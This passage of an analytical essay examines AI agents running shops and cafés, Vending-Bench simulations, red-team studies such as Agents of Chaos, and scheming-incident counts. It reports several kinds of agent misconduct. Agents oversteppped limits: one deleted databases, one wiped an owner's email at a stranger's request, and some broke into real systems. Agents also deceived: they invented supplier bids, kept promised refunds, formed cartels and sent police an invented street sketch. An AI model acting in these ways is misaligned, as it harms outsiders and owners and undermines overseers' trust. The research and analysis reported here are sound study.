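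The applicant had missed the first interview, and the models read a history of frequent job changes as broad experience. Luna's choice did not go through because Andon Labs required at least one successful reference check, which the applicant couldn't provide. The models' response to this applicant is stronger evidence of leniency than the lateness is, because they had the warning signs in front of them, didn't have to remember a policy, and all gave the same answer. In the third stage, most of them treated the reference check as a step to attempt and carried on when it produced nothing.

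Models differ in how often they side with the employee or the business. In a set of invented dilemmas, GLM 5.2 favoured the employee 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol favoured the business 74% of the time, according to LobsterBlog. The right balance depends on the dilemmas, so these figures don't measure how well either model did.

### Eggs, gloves and a drawing of a street

Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, according to Andon Labs' post about the café, which Willison (2026) quotes. When the baristas explained that they had no stove, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly.

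Capability gaps like these hardly arose in the online cases. Mona had only text to go on for what the kitchen was like. It seems to have had information about which oven the café used, and its training data probably included many mentions of eggs bursting in microwaves, but it didn't connect the two until someone else did. It showed the same weakness with the tomatoes. Canned tomatoes do solve the problem of spoilage, but anyone who pictures the sandwich can see that they don't suit it.

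The 6,000 napkins and 3,000 disposable gloves probably have another cause. Two baristas who each used ten pairs of gloves a day would need 75 days to get through 3,000. One of them said that packages of gloves arrived "about once a day", according to Qahwa World, while Mona often failed to order bread. "Ordering isn't really her strong suit," the barista Kajetan Grzelczak told AFP, as quoted in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Mona may have reordered what the café already had and missed what had run out because it had a poor record of the stock. In that case the remedy is an inventory system like the one Anthropic built for Claudius, not a better understanding of kitchens. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

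Mona also applied to the police for the permit needed to put tables outside. The agent could apply by itself because the police's online service didn't require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for most official business. It generated a sketch of the street for the application, although it had never seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

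Mona could easily have found out what the street looked like. Luna sometimes asks its staff to photograph the shop, and Mona had baristas a few steps from the pavement. Yet with no information about the street's appearance, Mona submitted a drawing to an authority that would naturally take it for a real plan. That was a failure of judgment, whether or not Mona meant to mislead anyone. Nobody has published Mona's reasoning, and it may have treated the sketch as just another item the form required.

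When Mona noticed a mistaken order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order, so the supplier had to deal with the mistake too.

### What the businesses lost

By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to the Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report. LobsterBlog gives a remaining balance of $61,186 five months after the start, which means a loss of $38,814, but it does not name a source.

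If both figures are right, the shop lost about $26,000 between late April and mid-August, or roughly $7,000 a month, which is close to the rent. If rent and wages come out of the $100,000, sales would have covered nearly all the costs other than rent, but Andon Labs may have arranged to pay them separately. At the same rate, the money would run out in the spring of 2027, about two years before the lease ends.

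Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day, or around $15,000 a month, to break even, and half of that would go on rent. In *On Running a Real Business*, an essay written 13 days after the opening, Luna reported growing revenue, a new book club and deals with local artists, but admitted that curiosity about an AI shopkeeper would not sustain a three-year lease. In September, t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reported that the shop was still making a loss and that its staff were content. The founders had never expected a profit, according to SFist, although they had told Luna to make one.

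The café spent its money faster. By May it had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left, Daily Sabah reports. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so these figures are weak evidence about whether it could support itself.

### Publicity and other people's time

Barmann calls the shop a stunt with "no clear purpose" apart from marketing Andon Labs. He concedes that writing about it helps that marketing, and that the shop may also be an early sign of how real businesses will work. The publicity is useful to Andon Labs, which sells tests of AI systems. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the experiment "Anthropic-backed", which would give the maker of Luna's model a stake in it too. Observer instead names the start-up investor Y Combinator as Andon Labs' backer.

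The founders reply that they have no plans for a chain of shops. They believe AI managers are coming anyway and would "rather be the ones running it first while monitoring every interaction". Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, told Observer that too few people are measuring what AI can do. Petersson said on a podcast that the company's vision is "to automate everything". That sounds less like a warning than their other statements, though he added that the parts that fail show how far off that future is.

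The published results support the founders to some extent. A company interested only in attention would have had little reason to replay its hiring decisions 21 times, or to report that Luna needed a nudge before it dismissed anyone. But the headline "AI boss fires human" would attract more attention than "AI boss forgets its handbook and forgives everyone", which describes Luna more accurately.

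Stan quotes Petersson as saying that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner, and reports that he didn't think the experiment had shown AI to be the more ruthless boss. But he worries about later models. He told Inc. that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can dismiss them. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports his complaint that Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, contains nothing about AIs as employers.

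At Andon Market, Andon Labs published an account of its prompts, and people there took responsibility for the result. An ordinary business might not copy Andon Labs' safeguards. Its managers could ask an agent a leading question, get the recommendation they wanted, and tell an employee that the agent had made the decision. The employee would find that hard to challenge without seeing the question.

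None of this protects people outside the businesses who have to deal with them. Willison, who had objected to the AI Village's emails, thinks it is worse to make suppliers correct an agent's mistakes or to take up police time with an invented drawing. He wants a person to approve any action that affects others. One of the painters made a similar complaint about the shop in Claw Times' report, saying the company was "putting us through their AI experiments that ultimately serve only themselves". The painter finished the job and was paid.

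Andon Labs' published reasons are about the value of learning early how AI managers behave, and its protections cover its own employees, so neither addresses Willison's point about suppliers and officials. A person approving Mona's permit application would only have had to compare the sketch with the street outside.

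## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table applies the three questions about facts, skills and choices to eighteen episodes. "The fact" means the piece of information that mattered most to the outcome.

| Case | What was unexpected | Did the agent have the fact? | Did it have the skill? | What the setup allowed | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop | The job was done but the loop went on | Yes | Yes for stopping, unclear for the last restart | Administrator rights, no approvals | Judgment failure, then probably a capability gap |
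| Operator's eggs | The cheapest carton fell below a minimum order | The request, yes; the confirmation rule, undetermined | Probably | Use of saved credit cards | Probably a judgment failure |
| Claudius's discounts | Customers kept asking for favours | Undetermined | Yes | Control of prices and codes | Undetermined |
| Claudius's blazer | Staff questioned a colleague it had invented | Presumably | Undetermined | Unreviewed messages to customers | Lapse of ability, cause unknown |
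| Claudius's onion contract | An old law banned the deal | Not until someone told it | Yes | Offers without review | Capability gap |
| The newsroom shop | Reporters argued for free goods and forged papers | About the prices, yes; about the forgery, no | Yes, since it refused at first | Small orders without approval | Judgment failure on prices, undetermined on the papers |
| Replit | Queries came back empty, by the agent's account | Probably | Yes | Changes to live data | Probably a judgment failure |
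| PocketOS | A login detail did not match | Not about the volume | Yes | A token for the whole account, instant deletion | Capability gap about the volume, judgment failure in deleting it |
| Kiro at Amazon | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | The operator's own permissions | Setup failure, agent's part undetermined |
| Gemini CLI | A folder apparently did not exist | No | Undetermined | Moving every file at once | Probably a capability gap |
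| Yue's inbox | The inbox outgrew the context window | Probably not | Yes | Deleting mail | Probably a capability gap; the ignored stop orders are undetermined |
| DataTalks.Club | A record of live systems was on another laptop | Yes, by the time it deleted them | Yes | Commands without permission checks | Judgment failure |
| AI Village and Heifer | A charity said no | Yes, for Opus 4.1 | Yes | Email to anyone | Judgment failure |
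| AI Village thank-you notes | Most recipients did not answer | It had signs | Partly | Email to anyone | Judgment failure |
| Matplotlib | The project refused code from an agent | Yes | Yes | Publishing without approval | Judgment failure, if nobody directed it |
| Luna and the late employee | The lateness went on for weeks | The lateness, yes; the handbook, no | Yes, once asked | No scheduled review | Capability gap, perhaps with leniency |
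| Mona's eggs | The kitchen had no stove | Partly | No | Orders without approval | Capability gap |
| Mona's street plan | A permit needed a drawing of a street it had not seen | No, but it could have asked | Yes | Applications without review | Judgment failure |

In many of these cases the agent met an obstacle and tried another way. At PocketOS the obstacle was a login error, and at DataTalks.Club it was duplicates that the agent couldn't delete. The Village agents turned to email when Reddit blocked them. Trying something else is usually right in programming, and it is how Shlegeris's agent found the desktop after its scans had failed. But some obstacles are also reasons to stop. A failed login may mean that the agent isn't supposed to have access, and a maintainer's refusal certainly means that he doesn't want the code.

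The shopkeeping agents, Claudius and Luna, had the opposite fault and did most of their damage by agreeing to things. Like the coding agents, they may have reacted to the latest item in their context, fixing an error or granting a request without considering the whole situation. The agent that held the $1 Happy Hour could add up its losses correctly when someone asked. This explanation fits the 268 packages on Shlegeris's desktop less well because no message called for an upgrade, although nearly every message from the scaffold required a command.

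The cases also differ in how much people could undo. All or nearly all of the data in the three lost databases was recovered, but programmers could not get back the minutes they spent on unwanted email, and Shambaugh could not make readers forget an accusation. Most of the clearest judgment failures in the table affected outsiders, and restoring a backup does not undo harm to them.

### A simulated shop, 2025

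To see whether a failure shrinks as models improve, researchers need to test several models repeatedly in the same situation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation that led to Project Vend. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine. It looks for wholesalers on the web and orders from them by email, and a language model writes their replies. A second agent stands in for human labour by stocking the machine, collecting the cash and setting prices. A formula calculates daily sales from the price, the weekday, the weather and the variety on offer.

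A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at cost. Most models had five runs, and one person did the same job for five hours through a chat window.

| | Mean net worth | Worst net worth | Fewest units sold in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 0 |
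| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 0 |
| One person | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than two and a half times what the person made, and in its best run it identified that sales rose at weekends. But it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one, so an owner who had seen one of the good runs would have had the wrong idea of what to expect from the next. The person made only one attempt, so we don't know how much their results would have varied.

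Most breakdowns began with a small misunderstanding. The agent saw a delivery date in a supplier's confirmation and assumed the goods had arrived that morning, but they were due later in the day. It told the second agent to stock the machine and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet also misread the rules and thought it would fail after ten days without a sale. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center as an "automated cyber financial crime", though only within the simulation. The scaffold kept prompting it to continue, and it answered that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement.

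Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a supplier of keeping its money without sending the goods, which had arrived after the model last checked. It wrote to the supplier every day and shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. Not all such runs ended badly. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful, then noticed the date on an old delivery email and began selling again.

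The first mistake in these runs was a capability gap. The agents could have checked the stock list again with one request, so failing to do so was arguably poor judgment. But the messages to the FBI are hard to describe as judgment of any kind. They are more like Claudius's claim to be wearing a blazer than like the decision to delete a database.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory explains the breakdowns. Their agents saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, plus whatever notes they looked up. Across nine models, the day this memory filled up had a correlation of just 0.167 with the day sales stopped, and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. But the correlation is that low largely because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory filled on day 111. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.81.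 Even 0.81 wouldn't prove that memory was the cause, because an agent that spends fewer messages on each simulated day will both fill its memory and stop selling later. Better evidence for their view comes from another test, in which GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. If forgetting caused the breakdowns, the larger memory should have helped.

### Higher balances and broken promises, 2026

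*Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds delays and suppliers who behave badly. The main score is again an average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. In another version, the Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

Scores on the new version have risen quickly. From the same starting balance of $500, Gemini 3 Pro ended its year with about $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,017, according to Inc. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July 2026. The simulation includes late deliveries, so a model that does this well has presumably stopped treating them as catastrophes. The two versions are too different to compare directly, but the failure that ruined many of the 2025 runs seems to have become much less common.

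In Andon Labs' tests, the newer models were more calculating than any of the 2025 models. Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and kept the money, which was about 0.04% of its final balance. It also lied to suppliers about exclusivity. Futurism reports that in the Arena it organised a price cartel, then sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Haiku's threats were absurd, but it seems to have believed that the supplier had cheated it.

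Whether these were judgment failures depends partly on the rules of the simulation. The score counts only the final balance. In the 2025 version, nothing in the sales formula made customers avoid a dishonest shop, and if the same is true of the later version, keeping the refund raised the score. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a brief trade report, says that the models knew they were in a simulation. If so, lying to a supplier is a little like bluffing at cards. It would still be a poor habit in an agent later put in charge of a real shop, because the owner would be relying on it to recognize that the shop was not a simulation.

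The most dishonest run was not necessarily the most profitable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Opus 5 reached its record while inventing supplier bids, ignoring complaints and breaking agreements with rival agents. But according to TechFeed, the record comes from the solo test, which has no rival agents. In an Arena round on 24 July, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, but it had also been dishonest, talking its rivals into a minimum price and then undercutting them.

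The record also shows no single trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, published in May 2026, reports that price-fixing was the only one of the earlier tricks that Opus 4.8 still used, and that it did so less often. It also earned less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Greater honesty may have reduced its earnings, but there are at least two other possible explanations. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the scaffold had to compact its context more than twice as often. It was also weak against hostile agents, according to a post by Andon Labs' co-founder that Backlist copied.

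The earlier conduct returned two weeks later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 telling a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist, and planning to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechFeed reports that Anthropic then presented Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, five days before the article about the invented bids. Both claims can be true, since a model may rarely lie in ordinary conversations but often lie when doing so raises its score.

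*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, lists similar tests for online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket, and notes that the end result alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some of the newer tests therefore trace each gain or loss to the action that caused it. Doing the same here would show how much of the $11,182 came from lying.

### Six agents among twenty researchers

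In Vending-Bench, the agent has one owner and one aim. The Village, Matplotlib and newsroom cases involved several people who wanted different things. In a February 2026 experiment described in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues deliberately reproduced that situation with six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, persistent memory, access to a Discord server and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them.

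Shapira and colleagues selected eleven case studies, which include agents obeying people who were not their owner, revealing private data, mistaking one person for another, wasting computing power, passing unsafe habits to other agents, and partly losing control of a system. The researchers aimed to show that such failures exist, for which one example is enough, and not to estimate how often they happen. They had also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. That advice is sound, but several operators in the table ignored similar advice.

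The best-known of the eleven cases concerns an agent called Ash, which belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, then let slip that the secret existed. Natalie told it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, because nobody had finished setting one up, so it offered weaker solutions. When she kept pressing, Ash proposed resetting the whole account as a "nuclear" option, asked her twice to confirm, and went ahead.

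The reset removed the email program from Ash's machine but left the message on the provider's server, where Chris later found it. Ash reported that the secret was gone. It had also lost its access to email, which had taken a lot of human help to set up. "You broke my toy," Chris told it. The next day, Ash gave the lesson as "Nuclear options work" in a Moltbook post about the incident.

The missing tool and the false belief about where the email was stored were capability gaps. Destroying an owner's email to protect a stranger's fictional password was a judgment failure. Unlike many other agents, Ash stopped and asked before taking an irreversible step, but it asked the person who wanted the deletion rather than the person who would lose the email. A rule such as "ask before deleting" would have made no difference unless it specified whom to ask.

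In others of the eleven cases, agents recognised a danger only when it was made explicit. Jarvis refused to give out the Social Security number in an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it when asked for that instead. Someone who claimed to be in a hurry got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine. In another trial, Ash was asked to watch a file and started two background programs with no instruction to stop. When asked what would happen with ten files, it correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

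Shapira and colleagues describe the shortcoming with a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined tasks by itself. One at level 3 can also tell when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. They place their agents at level 2, although the agents could already send mail, install software and rewrite their own instructions. Yet in daily use, the same agents often kept asking their owners for detailed directions, even when told to act alone. The problem was therefore the timing of their questions more than the amount, as Fowler also found with Operator.

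### Consistent errors and random ones

To prevent a repeat, an operator needs to know whether the agent would do the same thing again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) separates two parts of a model's error by giving the model the same task many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The average squared error is bias² + variance. The paper calls variance divided by this total the "error-incoherence", which runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes have no pattern.

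Suppose a shop needs 100 cans, and three agents each place the order twice.

| Agent | Its two orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 119 and 121 | 120 | 400 | 1 | 401 | 0.2% |
| B | 80 and 120 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| C | 100 and 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

A and B are almost equally wrong. The owner can correct A by subtracting 20 from every order, once someone has noticed the pattern. No such correction exists for B, because its orders are always either too high or too low, and the errors average out to zero.

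Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error became. Because harder questions take longer, they also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more random in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although about as many attempts were correct. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but as random or more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

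When a model can answer the same question repeatedly, averaging the answers reduces random error. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to a sixteenth. This wouldn't have helped the PocketOS agent, because it couldn't repeat the deletion of the volume. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about actions in the world, which usually can't be reset. A scaffold could instead have the agent produce several plans before it acts, and stop it if the plans disagree. This would catch an agent like B, whose errors vary between attempts, but not one like A, which makes the same error each time.

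In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that people can learn very little about danger from incoherence measured as a share of error, because a nearly perfect model whose few mistakes are scattered would count as highly incoherent. He also reads the results on model size as leaning against the paper, with larger models mostly at least as consistent as smaller ones. One of the researchers conceded in a reply that "coherence" was a confusing word and that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised the post. The researcher defended the finding on length as extremely robust.

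*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions that finding. A short line of reasoning may justify only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. This objection is strongest for multiple-choice questions and weaker for the programming tasks, where Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern in how many tests the models' code passed.

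The main difficulty in comparing the cases in the table is that each happened only once. Nobody knows how often the same agent, given the same login error, would delete the PocketOS volume. Luna's hiring decision is an exception. Andon Labs replayed it, and the agent recommended the same applicant at the first assessment every time, so if that choice was a mistake, it was a consistent one. Claudius's claim about a blazer looks more like a random mistake. The inflated story about Heifer is harder to classify as consistent or random, because four Claude models each told a version of it, but the later ones got it from the others.

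This division doesn't match the one between capability and judgment. Mona's belief about the oven and Luna's soft spot for applicants may both be consistent errors, though the first is ignorance and the second is leniency. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a related criticism, that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. Operators can still use the measure to decide how to look for errors. A handful of trials before the agent starts work will reveal a consistent error, but a random one may not appear until the thousandth occasion. If Hägele and colleagues are right about length, agents that work for days will make more random errors.

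### Whether capability brings judgment

One view is that the failures are engineering gaps that engineers are closing. Anthropic took this view when it blamed Claudius's failures in the first month largely on missing tools. Much of the evidence supports it, including the shop's later profits, the effect of restoring the rule in Chen's experiment, and the safeguards that Replit and Railway added. In early 2025, a late delivery was enough to end a simulated business. A year later, the lead agent at Andon Labs' café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune. On this view, judgment is another skill that improves with training, as it did for the smaller model in HiL-Bench, and permissions and approvals limit the damage in the meantime.

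The opposing view is that a more capable model doesn't necessarily have better judgment. It achieves its goal more effectively, which makes it more dangerous when the goal leaves something out. The vending results are the best evidence for this, because the model with the highest solo balance also invented bids and ignored complaints. *No More, No Less* found only a weak link between a model's ability and how well it keeps to the task. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds four failures by leading models in staged tests, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud, all of which took skill. Petersson and Backlund's company concludes that even the best models should not run a real business without human supervision.

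The engineering view is weakest for the agents that had everything they needed, such as Opus 4.1 when it wrote about Heifer, Claude at DataTalks.Club, Rathbun, and Luna in its job interviews. An engineer can and should require approval for each of their actions. But this prevents the harm without improving the agent's decisions, and it works only for actions someone has thought of in advance.

The hiring replays are also evidence against the engineering view. If this kind of leniency declined as models became more capable, at least one of the seven should have hesitated, but none did.

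The pessimistic view explains other cases badly. In the onion contract, the loss of Gupta's files, the first deletions from Yue's inbox and Mona's order of eggs, no agent seems to have put a goal ahead of anyone's interests, and one more fact or a check would probably have prevented the mistake. The view must also explain why more capable models recommended dismissal more reliably in replays of the lateness case, and why Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before and after it, both of which deceived. If judgment had simply failed to improve, Opus 4.8 should have lied as much as its predecessors.

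People disagree partly because they use "judgment" to mean two things. An agent has to notice when something is missing or when a step is large enough to need permission, and it has to give proper weight to other people once it has noticed them. Noticing looks like a skill, and there is fairly good evidence that it improves with training, exploration and reminders. How well models weigh other people has varied between releases with no clear relation to ability, which suggests that it depends on what the developer trained the model to prioritize. If so, the optimists are mostly right about Gupta's folder, and the pessimists are mostly right about the $3.50.

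This is still a guess based on a small number of models, most of them made by one company and tested by another that works closely with it. Andon Labs could test it fairly inexpensively by running Vending-Bench 2 three times with the same model: once unchanged, once with an instruction to pay every refund the agent promises, and once with customers who stop buying from a shop that cheats them. If the instruction alone ended the cheating, the fault would lie in the operator's incomplete instructions. If the model paid refunds only when cheating lost it sales, it would be noticing the customers but giving their interests no weight of their own.

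## What incidents and field experiments cannot show

Most of the eighteen episodes in the comparison became known because something memorable happened. People have little reason to write about an agent that renames a thousand files correctly, or one that puts a wrong figure in a spreadsheet nobody checks. The cases therefore show that agents can fail in these ways, but they are much weaker evidence of how often agents fail, or why.

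### How a failure becomes an incident

Researchers can count a failure only if someone has noticed it and chosen to publish it. Lemkin, Crane, Yue and Grigorev all publicly described their own losses, but a bank whose agent had deleted a database would have good reasons not to.

The AI Incident Database relies on submitted reports, mostly news articles. Its entry for the PocketOS deletion, Incident 1469, is based on a single PC Gamer article. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports that the database logged incidents 1153 to 1253 from August to October 2025, or about one a day. These included deepfake scams and data leaks as well as incidents involving agents, and some had come to light late or had waited to be processed. The database may therefore add many entries in a month just because its editors are catching up.

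The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event and uses AI to explain why the event qualifies. An "incident" requires harm that has already happened, while a "hazard" is an event that could have led to harm. The PocketOS case is included because the company's customers lost reservations and records. Andon Labs' agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5, but a person stopped the order, so that case would be less likely to count as an incident. Near misses like this are useful for judging an agent, because the agent made the same mistake whether or not someone caught it.

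The machine-written reasons can also vary from article to article. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* groups three articles about Andon Market, two of which share a headline. The monitor's reasons for one of those two are labour rights, privacy and a painter's distress, while its reason for the other is breaches of legal obligations.

Entries in the OECD's monitor also differ in what they count. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) treats a study of nearly 700 cases as one incident, so the study adds as much to the monitor's total as the deletion at PocketOS.

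A list that researchers compile themselves has other biases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR selected 18 of them as the most interesting cases from its own tests. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, and only three come from OpenAI. This difference reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare. According to METR, routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, because no agent took effective steps to erase the evidence. But a case in which an agent did so would be much less likely to reach the list, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

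The remedy is to decide which sessions to examine before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking a random sample or every session from a given month. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, after finding that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. Only an organisation that holds the logs can run such a search, so outsiders have to either get access to the logs or trust the organisation's findings.

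### A count of 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, looked for cases that news-based databases miss. Its AISI-funded study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), collected posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chat.

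| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer doesn't share. But its 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a broader category that includes disobedience without concealment. The lowest qualifying score, which 516 of them received, allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or doubts about credibility. None scored 9, and only the attack on Shambaugh scored 8.

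The data also include the DataTalks.Club incident, the disputed outage at Amazon, and the incident with Yue's inbox. The study describes the agent in Yue's case as "explicitly ignoring" her orders to stop, although it may never have received them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals, and that limited ability may explain the more serious losses. The 698 cases are better understood as reports of agents doing something unwanted than as proven cases of scheming.

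Two people rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their combined verdict. This is a respectable result, but 52 posts are too few to detect rare errors, which matter when a model selects 895 posts from 183,420. If it wrongly passed one unsuitable post in 500, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes. The true error rate may be lower, since the prompt instructed the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

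The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Common Dreams reported this as AI systems scheming "nearly five times as often", which treats a count as a rate. If people were also using agents five times as much, the rate of incidents per use would not have changed. Use was certainly growing. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February.

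Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use among the possible explanations. They also note that the number of posts passing the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. This gives reason to doubt that people were simply talking about the subject more, but it doesn't show how many more people had an agent that could delete their files.

The original study found 319 incidents in its final month, in late winter. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) later reported more than 300 for July, nearly double the number for June. If the method hadn't changed, the monthly count was well below the late-winter level in June and back near it in July, so it had not risen steadily.

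An opinion piece in Sify rejects the study's conclusions altogether, arguing that no AI is scheming or lying and that people should watch the companies instead. "Scheming" is a strong word for much of what is in the data, but files were still deleted, and a user who has lost them needs to know what happened.

### How often agents fail

The 698 incidents cannot be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows on how many occasions a failure could have occurred. The rate would be about 7 per 100,000 sessions if people held 10 million sessions with AI systems during those five months, but only about 7 per 100 million if they held 10 billion.

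Usage data give a rough idea of the missing denominator, the total number of sessions. Anthropic analysed a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that the tool's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If those 235,000 people had each spent 20 hours a week for 22 weeks, they would have used it for about 100 million hours. If they had only 10 million sessions, each would have lasted ten hours on average, which seems too long. The larger denominator may therefore be nearer the truth, especially as the 698 incidents also involve chatbots and other companies' agents.

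The numerator is just as uncertain. If users posted only one in a hundred failures on X, about 70,000 failures occurred, and the actual rates were a hundred times higher than those above.

In Anthropic's earlier study, Claude classified 998,481 tool calls and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, in 80% of cases and some human involvement in 73%. The last two figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The study covers only Anthropic's models and often couldn't distinguish real actions from tests.

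Even 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Most were presumably harmless, since an ordinary email to a customer counts as irreversible. The percentage also depends on the context available to the classifier. The PocketOS agent said it had expected its deletion to affect only test data, and a classifier given the same context might have classified the deletion that way too. The loss later turned out to be reversible.

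Averages are also a poor guide to unusual deployments. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds before the agent stops or someone interrupts it, whereas Claudius ran a shop for a month. Experienced users let Claude act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A failure rate measured among cautious beginners doing small tasks wouldn't apply to experienced users.

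A record with no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate if someone has counted the runs. If each run has an independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and supporting a claim that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

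The shortcut doesn't work for very small samples, so the equation has to be solved exactly. Four models recommended dismissal in all three replays of Luna's case, and for each of them the exact upper limit on the chance of deciding otherwise is 63%.

The runs must also resemble the situation that matters, as Yue's weeks of tests on a small inbox did not.

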